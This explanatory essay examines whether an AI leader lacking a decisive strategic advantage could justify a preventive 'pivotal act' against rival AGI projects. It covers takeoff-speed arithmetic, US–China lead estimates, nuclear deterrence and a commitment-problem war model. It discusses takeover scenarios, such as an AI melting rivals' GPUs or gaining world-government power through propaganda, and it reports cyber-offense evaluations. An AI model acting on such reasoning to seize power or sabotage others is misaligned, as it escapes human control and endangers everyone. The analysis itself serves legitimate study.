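# Preemptive action by an AI leader without a decisive advantage

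## What is a decisive advantage, and what does acting without one mean?

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some observers expect that whoever succeeds first will be able to dominate everyone else. Others worry more that a careless developer will build AGI and cause an irreversible disaster. Either belief gives the leading developer a reason to stop its rivals, and AI researchers and security scholars have argued for some years about whether it should or could do so.

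Suppose a developer has AI systems that nobody else will match for about four months. Its managers believe that the next generation of systems will be dangerous in careless hands, that two of their rivals are careless, and that their own systems could disable those rivals' computing centres. An attack would settle the matter if the rivals never recovered, whether or not it was justified. But if they were running again by the following spring, it would have achieved little. The developer's lead would be over, and the rivals would know what to expect from another attack and might have a nuclear-armed government behind them.

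Ideas of this kind have reached policy advice. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to keep China from getting AGI. An exercise is far from a plan to intervene, but the recommendation shows that somebody thinks the choice could arise.

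### The lead and the decisive advantage

The AI leader is the company or state whose AI systems are the most capable at a given time. Its lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability.

A lead is therefore a length of time, and how much stronger it makes the leader depends on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Suppose, simplifying greatly, that capability is a single quantity that doubles every *D* months. A leader who is *L* months ahead is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as its rival. With a lead of three months and a doubling time of a year, the ratio is about 1.2. If the doubling time is one month, the ratio is 8, and if it is one week, the ratio is above 8,000. These figures can't be taken literally, because nobody has such a measure of capability, and eight times the capability need not bring eight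 times the power. But they illustrate how the same three-month lead can be a small advantage or a very large one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of a decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A leader with such an advantage can dominate its rivals however they respond.

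This standard is demanding and relative. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be far too little today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since the dominant party might have to be safe from existing and future attacks. The managers in the example would therefore not have a decisive advantage just because they could wreck a rival's computing centres. The rival would also have to be unable to rebuild or to hit back in a way that matters.

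The phrase "and other advantages" in Bostrom's definition also matters. In an online discussion of his chapter, opened by Katja Grace in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant gave the example of the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men with better technology twice brought down empires of millions. Others objected that the Spaniards had also accidentally brought diseases and had won over many local rebels. Someone later replied that an AI seeking power could find local allies too. These points all seem right, and they suggest that a decisive advantage depends on the whole political situation, of which the leader's machines are only one part. A leader that has excellent systems but lacks allies may therefore overestimate its advantage.

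Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give a more tractable version for states. They name two conditions for artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to bring what they call a decisive military advantage. First, it must produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, because if the improvement is gradual, other states can start their own projects and keep rough parity. Second, it must undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, took a similar view of speed in the discussion that Grace opened. He thought that if AI research suddenly became most of what matters in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%, but that a slow change would not matter much.

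The nuclear condition looks harder to meet than the first. A state with a second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, so a leader would have to remove that capability to dominate it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the fear that advanced AI might find an adversary's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The question is one of the main points of dispute in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers from Perry World House and RAND.

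Whether a leader has a decisive advantage depends heavily on the offense–defense balance, meaning whether attacking or defending takes fewer resources and is more likely to succeed at a given state of technology. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping states or smaller groups to invent biological weapons. If attack becomes easy for everyone, a leader can strike first more easily, but its rivals can also retaliate more easily. A leader whose rivals can easily hurt it in return does not have a decisive advantage.

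Capability also doesn't turn into power by itself. CNAS, writing about AGI in general, argues that a state that had it would still need to apply it to particular valuable tasks, at a cost competitive with other ways of doing them, and might sometimes fail. A leader could therefore be well ahead in the laboratory but only slightly ahead in anything that would help it stop a rival.

### The pivotal act

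The idea that the leader *ought* to stop its rivals is discussed using the term "pivotal act". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field that studies how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, defined the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. The entry, *Pivotal act*, defines it as covering "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It calls this a guarded term, meaning that people will want to stretch it and should not. The term earlier covered catastrophes too, but since about late 2021 researchers have used it only for good events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one.

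A card game in the same entry shows how large an effect must be to count as pivotal. A dealer goes through a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, with red aces good and black aces ruinous. A joker that permanently kept any ace from turning up would matter enormously, though it might not be a good thing. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that made the dealer 1% slower would be neither pivotal nor enormously important.

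Nothing in this definition requires force. One of the examples on Arbital is an AI that copies some fifty human researchers into software and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed, so that they have time to solve the safety problem properly. But the list of candidates also includes a limited AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, in the nice case only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage, and people have argued most about this sort of act. In 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who said that he had heard the case for it from dozens of people, set it out in three steps:

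1. AGI is dangerous and could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI in the end, and people will die out.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to build the means of destroying the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps, with a small amendment, but rejects the third. One reason is that outsiders who saw good evidence of the danger could help regulate it. Another is that even the intention to strike would frighten other developers.

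There is another gap in the argument, and it opens whether or not one shares his objections. The first two steps concern what will happen if nobody stops the other projects. They leave open whether the first group *can* stop them. To be first is only to hold a place in an order, and a group that is first by four months gets the same advice as a group that is first by ten years. What the argument needs is a further premise, that the first group is able to stop every other project and keep it stopped. Anyone who grants that has granted a decisive strategic advantage or something close to it. (Perhaps a group could hold back every AI project on earth without ruling anyone in other respects, but it is hard to see how it would enforce this against an unwilling great power.)

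Without that premise, the act would probably only cause a delay. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* is a forum post that criticizes applying the term to things that put AGI off for a few years or decades. A commenter replied that such a delay could still be pivotal if it came with a second plan for using the time. If that plan needed six years to make the world safe, a six-year delay would be enough. A usable test, then, is whether the delay would last at least as long as the work it makes room for. A leader who attacks without knowing either length can only guess whether it will.

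In *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees that humanity should make a large change of course to become safer, but he objects to trying to achieve the whole change through a single act by a single person, institution or AI system. He prefers what he calls a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions bring about the change over time.

### Preventive attacks under the name of preemptive ones

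In strategic studies, a preemptive attack is one a state makes because it believes its rival is about to strike. A preventive attack comes earlier, when the rival is not preparing to attack but is growing stronger, and the attacker would rather fight now than later. A state usually attacks preventively because it believes it has a window, a period in which it can act with an advantage it will later lose.

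Writers on AI often use "preemptive" for both preemption and prevention. Katzke and Futerman, for example, call attacks on a superintelligence project preemptive because they would have to come before the superintelligence exists. In the older vocabulary this is prevention, because the attacker means to forestall a capability and no attack is imminent. Other authors keep to the stricter usage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which criticizes proposals that great powers threaten each other's AI projects, describes these as "threats of preventive war". The label matters because claiming to preempt an attack means claiming a kind of self-defence, and a government that destroys a laboratory because of what it may produce in a year has a much weaker claim to that.

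Neither "preemptive" nor "preventive" quite fits the pivotal act, because its advocates fear a rival's accident at least as much as a rival's strength, and the rival may be entirely peaceful. "Preventive" is closer, since no attack is imminent in this case either.

Leaders and followers can both have a preventive motive. A state that is behind may attack to stop others from getting AGI first, while a state that already has AGI may attack to stop others from getting it too. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine the variables that would push a state towards such an attack. In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they apply their framework to three scenarios. They conclude that war is improbable in absolute terms, but that an attack is relatively more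 likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is a judgement based on imagined cases, since there are no real ones to count.

### Who acts, against whom, and by what means

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A strike would mean something quite different in each.

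A company that disables a competitor in its own country commits a crime, and its government can arrest its managers and seize its machines. Christiano thought in 2014 that an economically dominant AI firm was considerably more likely to have its assets taken by force than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. A company would therefore need a decisive advantage over its own government as well as its competitors. If the competitor is abroad, the company also exposes its home country to retaliation, because the foreign government may not believe or care that the company acted on its own.

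A government can legislate against a company on its own soil or confiscate its assets, so it hardly needs to attack it. A nuclear-armed state is a more difficult target, and Rendall and colleagues observe that the two countries leading AI development, the United States and China, are both nuclear powers. They find it hard to imagine either one going to war to stop the other from doing something ostensibly harmless, but they think either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were a rival with a decisive strategic advantage.

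The mildest form of preemptive action is a threat to stop the rival if it doesn't stop on its own. A threat does no damage if the rival gives way, but it reveals the leader's intentions, and if the rival ignores it, the leader must either act or back down. Sabotage is damage short of open force, done through computer networks or by insiders, and the leader can hope to deny it. A military attack does its damage openly. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option. In the scenario he was discussing, China has AGI first, so the attacker is the follower, but the order of danger is presumably much the same for a leader. The milder means may also be less effective. Rendall and colleagues think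 it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work.

A leader could easily act on an advantage that it wrongly believes is decisive. AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe present assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and frequently wrong, so two sides could go to war with each expecting to win. A leader might also know that its advantage falls short and strike anyway, hoping that some delay is better than none. In either case, it would have to deal with its rivals' response, which a decisive advantage would have let it ignore.

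## How large a lead would the act need?

A leader that wants to end the danger from other projects by force has to disable every serious rival, keep them all disabled, and survive whatever they and their governments do in response. The lead it needs depends on takeoff speed and on what the rivals can copy, rebuild or fire back, so no fixed number of months is always enough.

### What the attack has to achieve

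When Critch published his case against pivotal acts in 2022, a commenter asked what the successful team would do after melting the GPUs. (GPUs are the chips on which developers train AI, and melting them is a stock example in this debate.) The commenter argued that every government would regard the team as an enemy and would destroy it unless it could defend itself militarily. Countries would then rebuild the chip factories and carry on as before, in a more hostile world. So the team would need an AI that could defeat every army, and to prevent a general collapse it would probably also have to become the government or win the existing governments over. The commenter doubted that such an AI would be much easier to build safely than a fully trustworthy superintelligence. If that is right, the plan loses its appeal, which was that it required only a limited AI.

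Another participant conceded that melting the GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new ones, but denied that the team strictly needed military strength. An AI might produce propaganda that kept governments from turning hostile, or build tiny machines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to eradicate and do little else. The participant meant these as illustrations, not serious proposals, and they did not persuade the first commenter. To that commenter, propaganda on that scale seemed like another way of becoming the world government, and people would find ways around whatever definition of a GPU the machines used. Someone else added that the chip-melting example was only meant to suggest how much power a pivotal act requires.

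The objector seems to have the stronger argument. Armies may not be necessary, but any substitute has to work everywhere and keep working against people who are trying to defeat it. That probably takes roughly as large a lead as winning a war would.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney considers Chinese attacks on American projects to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), and notes that similar dynamics could apply with the roles reversed. Developers' computing power is fairly easy to sabotage because it is currently concentrated in a few places. But a determined state might continue in hardened underground data centres, or spread its training runs over many sites. The most extreme measure Delaney lists is a set of nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck power grids and electronics over a wide area. He expects even that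 to set AI development back by years, and milder measures would presumably delay it less.

A delay does help the leader by lengthening its lead. If a rival needs *R* months to recover and the leader keeps working meanwhile, a lead of *L* months grows to about *L* + *R*. A leader four months ahead that sets its rival back a year is then sixteen months ahead. The attack could therefore turn an advantage that wasn't decisive into one that is. But this requires the leader's own work to continue undisturbed, and a rival with any means of retaliating is likely to try to disrupt it. If the leader also loses a year, its lead is four months again and its rival is now hostile.

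The ability to attack rivals also doesn't prove that a team has a large lead. One participant in the 2022 discussion argued that a team able to destroy all competing projects should conclude that takeoff is fast. Another replied that the team's AI might just have spent a month finding a few bugs in Linux and TensorFlow, which are widely used software, and written something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Such a program could stop many projects at once, but the team might not be far ahead in anything else, and its rivals would start fixing the bugs.

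### What a lead in months is worth

Suppose again that capability doubles at a steady rate, with figures that are only illustrative. If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival. If it doubles every two weeks, the same lead contains between eight and nine doublings and makes the leader about 400 times as capable. One participant in the discussion of Critch's argument imagined a more extreme case, in which a one-day lead would be plenty because the leader's AI could seize unlimited power in a millisecond.

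Delaney notes that getting superintelligence a week before a rival does not automatically make a state supreme. If the follower's systems always stay nearly as good as the leader's, the leader probably cannot dominate it.

A leader also doesn't get the full benefit of faster progress as soon as it begins. Suppose a rival follows the same path seven months later, and progress suddenly jumps from one doubling a year to one a month. When the leader reaches the jump, it is about 1.5 times as capable as the rival. A month later the ratio is still below 3. It reaches 128 only after seven months, when the rival is about to reach the jump itself. So the leader has to wait for most of its advantage, and its rivals can see what is happening in the meantime. Delaney thinks that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A much faster one might take China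 by surprise, while a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage.

### How far ahead the leaders are now

The research organisation Epoch AI compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, where every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Other estimates are similar. Inc. Russia reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier overall. In June David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Later in the year 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put it at six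 and a half months across dozens of tests.

Some analysts nevertheless think the lead has almost gone. Axios cites Sacks's figure alongside Stanford's AI Index Report, which suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate, published on 5 October, that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind on benchmark scores, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The 3% comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best 83.4.

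These findings conflict less than they appear to, because some measure the gap in test scores and others measure it in months. Two models can both score near a test's maximum even though one got there half a year earlier. The estimates in months are more useful to a leader that wants to know how long its rivals will need to catch up.

The newest figures suggest the opposite of Bloomberg's. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected that China's lag could grow to nine months, partly because the US government had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. On another composite index, Artificial Analysis's, the leading American model then scored 65 points and the leading Chinese one 47. The nine-month figure is a forecast, not a measurement, but opinion changed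 so much between October and November that a leader should hesitate to plan an attack around any single estimate.

For sabotage through computer networks, the gap in hacking ability matters most. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network. Breaking into it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this test as a closed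 model released almost seven months earlier.

AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warns against extending this result to other capabilities, and its simulated networks had no active defenders. It does not claim that open-weight models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later estimate by Alexander Barry, uses Epoch AI's cyber index and places GLM-5.3, a successor model, six to seven months behind. The two organisations used different tests, so the gap has not necessarily grown.

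If a company is to act, the lead that matters is the one over its nearest rival. These numbers don't measure that lead, which may be close to zero. The models that GLM-5.2 matched on the short tasks came from two competing American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and were both released in February 2026. The April jumps also came from both companies. A government can use the law against firms on its own soil, so the lead that matters to it is the one over foreign rivals. But comparisons by release date can understate a lead if a company holds back its best systems. Axios reported in June that the Trump administration was still debating how to release two new Anthropic models because of safety and national security concerns.

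The table applies the doubling formula to the shortest, average and longest gaps that Epoch AI found between the United States and China. It shows the leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's. Like the earlier example, it is only illustrative.

| Capability doubles every | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| four months | 2 | 3.4 | 11 |
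| month | 16 | 128 | about 16,000 |
| two weeks | about 400 | about 38,000 | over a billion |

The largest of these numbers are implausible, because a leader would run short of chips and power long before reaching them. But the seven-month column may show why people who agree about the size of the American lead can still disagree about whether it would be enough. A seven-month lead is a modest edge at one doubling a year, and a larger or better organised rival could offset it, but at one doubling a month it might be overwhelming if the leader could keep its advances to itself and put them to use in time.

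### Theft, copying and the time it takes to build things

The formula assumes that the rival has to make every advance for itself. But the rival could also steal the weights of the leader's model, the numbers set by training that let anyone with suitable hardware run it. A successful theft immediately eliminates the lead in models, however fast takeoff is. Delaney points out that if a laggard can still steal weights well into a period of very rapid progress, there may never be a large lead. Rendall and colleagues likewise mention analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

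Stealing the leader's model would not close a gap in computing power, however. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's. With a sixteenth of the hardware, a state could run only about a sixteenth as many copies of the same model, and Delaney thinks this might keep China from competing even with identical systems.

A rival can also learn from a model without stealing it, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies are widely believed to have made their great leaps this way, although several of them deny it, and that American developers have been strengthening their defences. If this belief is right, part of the rivals' apparent progress depends on access to the leader's products. The leader could then extend its lead by withdrawing that access, which would be far less dangerous than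 an attack.

The formula also treats capability as immediately usable. James Fearon, in his chapter for the Perry World House and RAND collection, stresses the delay between having an idea for a weapon and having the weapon. If an AI worked out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, somebody would still have to set up factories and production processes, and an army would then have to reorganise itself to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions on which people and departments want different things. Fearon doubts that intelligence alone can remove these conflicts, and suspects that the biggest military gains may go to whichever state reorganises its arms industry best.

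The leader stays ahead through a delay of this kind. If both sides need two years to turn a model into a weapon, the side that started four months earlier still finishes four months earlier. But for most of those two years the rival has an equally good model and some idea of what is coming, and it may find a countermeasure quicker to build than the weapon. The delay matters much less for a cyberattack, which needs no factory. A leader with a short lead will therefore be drawn towards cyberattacks, but rivals can probably repair the damage.

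### Whether a slow takeoff can give a decisive advantage

Christiano expects gradual progress shared by many people. He thinks each advance will build on slightly weaker systems already in wide use, so a leader's rivals will always have tools nearly as good as its own. On this view, a leader will rarely be able to impose itself on everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and Kaj Sotala, who published an essay called *Decisive strategic advantage without a hard takeoff* in 2016, disagree. They think a group could gain a decisive advantage even if takeoff were slow rather than "hard" (very fast).

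Part of the difficulty is that "slow" is relative. A three-year takeoff is slow compared with one that lasts a weekend, but if capability doubled every two months, it would still contain eighteen doublings, and a seven-month lead would make the leader about 11 times as capable as its rival. Delaney describes how a leader that has automated AI research could use such a margin to widen a small initial lead, interfere with its rivals' development, and build an economic, then an industrial and finally a military advantage.

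The more important disagreement is over whether the lead shrinks when progress accelerates. If the rival has to repeat every step, its research speeds up as many months after the leader's as it was already behind, so the lead stays the same length and becomes much more valuable. If the rival can rent the leader's systems, hire its staff or copy its methods, its research speeds up at almost the same time. If the time capability takes to double then falls from a year to a month, and the lead shrinks in proportion from seven months to about two and a half weeks, the leader is still only 1.5 times as capable as the rival. Christiano's conclusion depends on something like this second case, while the opposing conclusion depends on something closer to the first.

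The evidence so far falls between the two cases. The narrowing gap that AISI reports suggests that advances in hacking ability spread, and the low cost of open-weight models helps. A long run on AISI's simulated networks cost roughly $85 with the closed models it compared, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. But Epoch AI's figures show that Chinese developers have stayed several months behind for years, so the sharing is incomplete. It also depends on what the leaders choose to sell. A company that kept its best systems for its own research, out of caution or ambition, would make the world less like the one Christiano describes. The slow-takeoff argument therefore doesn't rule out a leader pulling away.

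Even if a slow takeoff can give a decisive advantage, it doesn't follow that a leader who is a few months ahead has one. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years after 1945, and it is disputed whether even that gave it an opportunity it could use. A leader in a slow takeoff would have to keep its advantage secret, or at least exclusive, long enough to make it large, and its rivals would have the same time to protect themselves.

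### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

Fearon thinks that even a leader 400 times as capable as its rival, by some reasonable measure, would be unable to conquer or safely dictate to a rival with well-protected nuclear forces. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons were new mainly because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This makes relative size and strength much less important. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons protect it from invasion, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up. Fearon argues that this wouldn't change if AGI made the United States vastly richer.

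To escape this situation with a first strike, a leader would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores all at about the same time. For example, if a state had 200 separate launchers and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 13%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker's chance of failure against each launcher could be no more than about 1 in 20,000.

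A very advanced AI might achieve such reliability, but Fearon argues that nobody could know beforehand that it had. The attack would happen only once and depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and it could not be fully rehearsed. Simulations would rest on assumptions that no one could check. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining sensor data to locate well-hidden forces may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. The target can make the problem harder by adding decoys.

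Attacks on the rival's command systems look easier, but Fearon expects their effects to be temporary. The attacker would therefore have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government. The rival can also disconnect these systems from outside networks and rely on codes printed on paper. Delaney has similar doubts about using swarms of miniature drones to block missile launchers with small explosions, because he thinks dozens of warheads might remain usable.

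Defence against missiles already in flight faces similar problems. A rival could fire missiles that change course unpredictably, smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon relays a suggestion that if AI made missile submarines easy to find in the ocean, states could move them into large lakes, such as Lake Baikal, where antisubmarine forces couldn't reach them.

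He concedes that an AI that could control the minds of generals and political leaders would defeat all these precautions if only one side had it. He also accepts that AI might improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, and that the scramble to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. Takeoff speed matters here too, because a state needs time to build new torpedoes or move its submarines, and an AI leader that advanced fast enough might strike before that work was finished. But a government can disperse its bombers or disconnect a network much faster than it can design a new weapon.

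Rendall and colleagues offer two replies. One is that the fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if such a strike would fail, because it might make states quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon largely agrees, since he too worries about each side's fear of the other in a crisis or at the start of a war. This is a good reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't help a leader judge whether its attack would succeed. If anything, it makes attacking less attractive, because the rival might fire at the first sign of an attack.

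The other reply challenges Fearon's whole way of reasoning. It argues that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them, and that Fearon uses the difficulty of defining superintelligence as an excuse to discount the threat. The gorilla comparison is a fair warning against treating his list of countermeasures as complete, since gorillas could not have foreseen rifles. Fearon's answer is that if we may credit AI with any power that physics permits, no precaution is ever adequate, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere at once. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

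Fearon is mainly concerned with invasion and with coercion over vital interests, and closing a rival's AI laboratories is a smaller demand. A government might well hesitate to risk its own destruction over some data centres, and it could retaliate in ways short of nuclear war. But the leader would have to keep the laboratories closed, and a nuclear-armed state would probably regard permanent foreign control over its most important technology as a threat to its vital interests.

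If superintelligence is as far beyond us as we are beyond gorillas, the leader's own managers cannot work out whether the attack would disarm their rival. They would have to rely on their system's forecast, which they could not test without starting the war.

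## Why would a leader strike when its lead is small?

A leader that attacks without a decisive advantage may lose the war, and both sides suffer losses from fighting whoever wins. Both would therefore do better to settle at once on something like the war's expected result. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, the leader has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The leader can then expect 50 from a war and the rival 30, so both gain from any division that gives the leader between 50 and 70. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made why states fight anyway the central puzzle about war. He argued that an explanation must show both that a state would gain from fighting and why its opponent couldn't offer it something better.

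### Promises the rival cannot keep

One explanation is the commitment problem, in which two sides would both gain from a bargain, but one of them will have a reason to break it once it is stronger. A rival that is four months behind would want to make a deal with a leader that is considering an attack. It can promise never to use its future AI to pressure the leader over trade, territory or anything else. But once it has caught up, it will be able to get more than the bargain gives it, and no court or police force can make a government keep such a promise. The leader can foresee this, so it has little reason to rely on the promise.

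In Fearon's argument, a declining state may attack even when each side knows exactly what the other wants and neither is especially aggressive. It attacks because it dislikes the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear that anyone will attack it. One of his examples is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. Another example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks nobody could have enforced such a deal and that it was hardly worth proposing.

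Delaney applies this argument to superintelligence and is pessimistic. Treaties normally have some force because other governments can punish a state that breaks them, for instance by withholding trade or military cooperation. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the punishment, and Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone is more likely than not to get such an advantage. Its rivals would then depend on its goodwill. They might happily accept a foreign superintelligence if its owner could guarantee to share the benefits and leave them alone, but the owner has no way to guarantee this.

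### The condition for a preventive attack

Suppose that the leader and its rival dispute a good that yields a benefit of 1 in every period. The good could be control over how the world uses advanced AI. If they fight, the winner keeps it for ever. The leader would win with chance *p* today but only with chance *q* from tomorrow, because the rival will be better able to defend itself. War costs the leader *c* and the rival *r* in every period from then on. Both sides give a benefit in the next period only *d* times the weight of the same benefit now, where *d* lies between 0 and 1. The condition for an attack then follows in four steps:

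1. If the leader attacks today, it can expect *p* − *c* per period. Adding up all the periods with their weights gives (*p* − *c*)(1 + *d* + *d*² + …), which equals (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).
2. If the leader waits, the rival can fight tomorrow and expect 1 − *q* − *r* per period. The rival will never settle for less than that, so the most it can credibly leave to the leader is the remainder, *q* + *r*.
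3. Today the rival is still weak and can give up the whole good, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *d*(*q* + *r*)/(1 − *d*).
4. The leader prefers war if attacking is worth more than this maximum. Multiplying both values by 1 − *d* gives *p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*q* + *r*).

The method comes from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In his examples of preventive war, fighting destroys a share of the good, but the reasoning is the same. He shows that several kinds of war share an underlying condition, a shift in power within a single period that exceeds the total loss the two sides would avoid by keeping the peace. When *d* is close to 1, the inequality above reduces to nearly the same condition, *p* − *q* > *c* + *r*. The leader attacks if waiting would reduce its chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined losses from war.

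For example, let *d* be 0.95, *q* be 0.3, and *c* and *r* both be 0.1. The right-hand side is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.43, and the leader should fight only if *p* is above 0.53. A leader that believes *p* is 0.60 when it is really 0.45 will attack by mistake. It expects 0.50 per period and gets 0.35 on average, although its rival could have credibly offered it up to 0.43.

The threshold is quite sensitive to the assumptions. The table starts from the same figures and changes one thing at a time.

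| Assumption changed | The leader should attack only if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Retaliation raises the leader's cost *c* to 0.4 | 0.83 |
| The rival, once stronger, leaves the leader only what it could get by fighting then | 0.34 |
| The leader's chances fall after ten periods instead of one | 0.74 |
| Victory lasts twelve periods, after which the leader gets the same terms as if it had waited | 0.78 |
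| Victory lasts only four periods | no value of *p* is high enough |

The third row is closest to Fearon's own model, in which the rising state makes the demands and takes all it can. His model differs in that war has a single cost at the start instead of one in every period. A leader that expects its rival to take all it can will attack at much worse odds than one that expects the rival to be as generous as it credibly can be. In the fourth row, the threshold is higher because the rival has ten periods to hand over the whole good. A fast takeoff is dangerous partly because it gives the weaker side less time to make concessions in exchange for peace.

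The last two rows matter most for a leader with a small lead. The basic model assumes that an attack settles the contest permanently, which such a leader cannot count on. If a period is three months, a setback of twelve periods lasts three years, and even a setback that long raises the threshold from about even odds to more than three in four. If retaliation also raises *c* to 0.4, even certain success doesn't justify the attack. The table doesn't count anything the leader might gain by using the three years to extend its lead.

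More generally, a small lead is a weak reason for a preventive war. Unless takeoff is fast, a leader that is only slightly stronger today has little to lose when its rival catches up, so *p* − *q* is small and the losses from war easily exceed it. If such a leader attacks, it either has a motive that isn't in the model or has made a mistake.

### Motives the model leaves out

In the model, each side is a single rational actor that cares only about its expected share of a divisible good. Both sides know all the figures, and no outsiders intervene. The rival's response is included only as part of the cost *c*, whereas in game models of the AI race the rival chooses how to respond.

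Dividing the good may not give the leader what it wants. Many advocates of a pivotal act worry more about a rival causing an accident than about its strength. A larger share of the profits wouldn't protect them from an accident, so the rival's best offer is worth less to them than the model assumes, and they will attack even at a lower chance of success. They also face a commitment problem, because a rival that promises to be careful will be tempted to cut corners when nobody is looking. But an attack is also worth less to such a leader than the model assumes if the leader's own AI might cause an accident, or if the attack drives the rival's project into hiding.

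A leader is also made up of people with different interests. Powell describes a government whose ruling faction is more likely to stay in power if the country fights and wins. The faction may then prefer war even though the country as a whole would gain from peace. The managers of a leading AI company could be in a similar position if they expected to lose their jobs or influence once a competitor overtook them, while shareholders and the public suffered most of the harm from an attack. Powell also argues that a state that would have to spend heavily forever to deter an attack may prefer to risk a war that would remove the threat. An AI leader that must guard its models and power stations against an equally capable rival might reason the same way.

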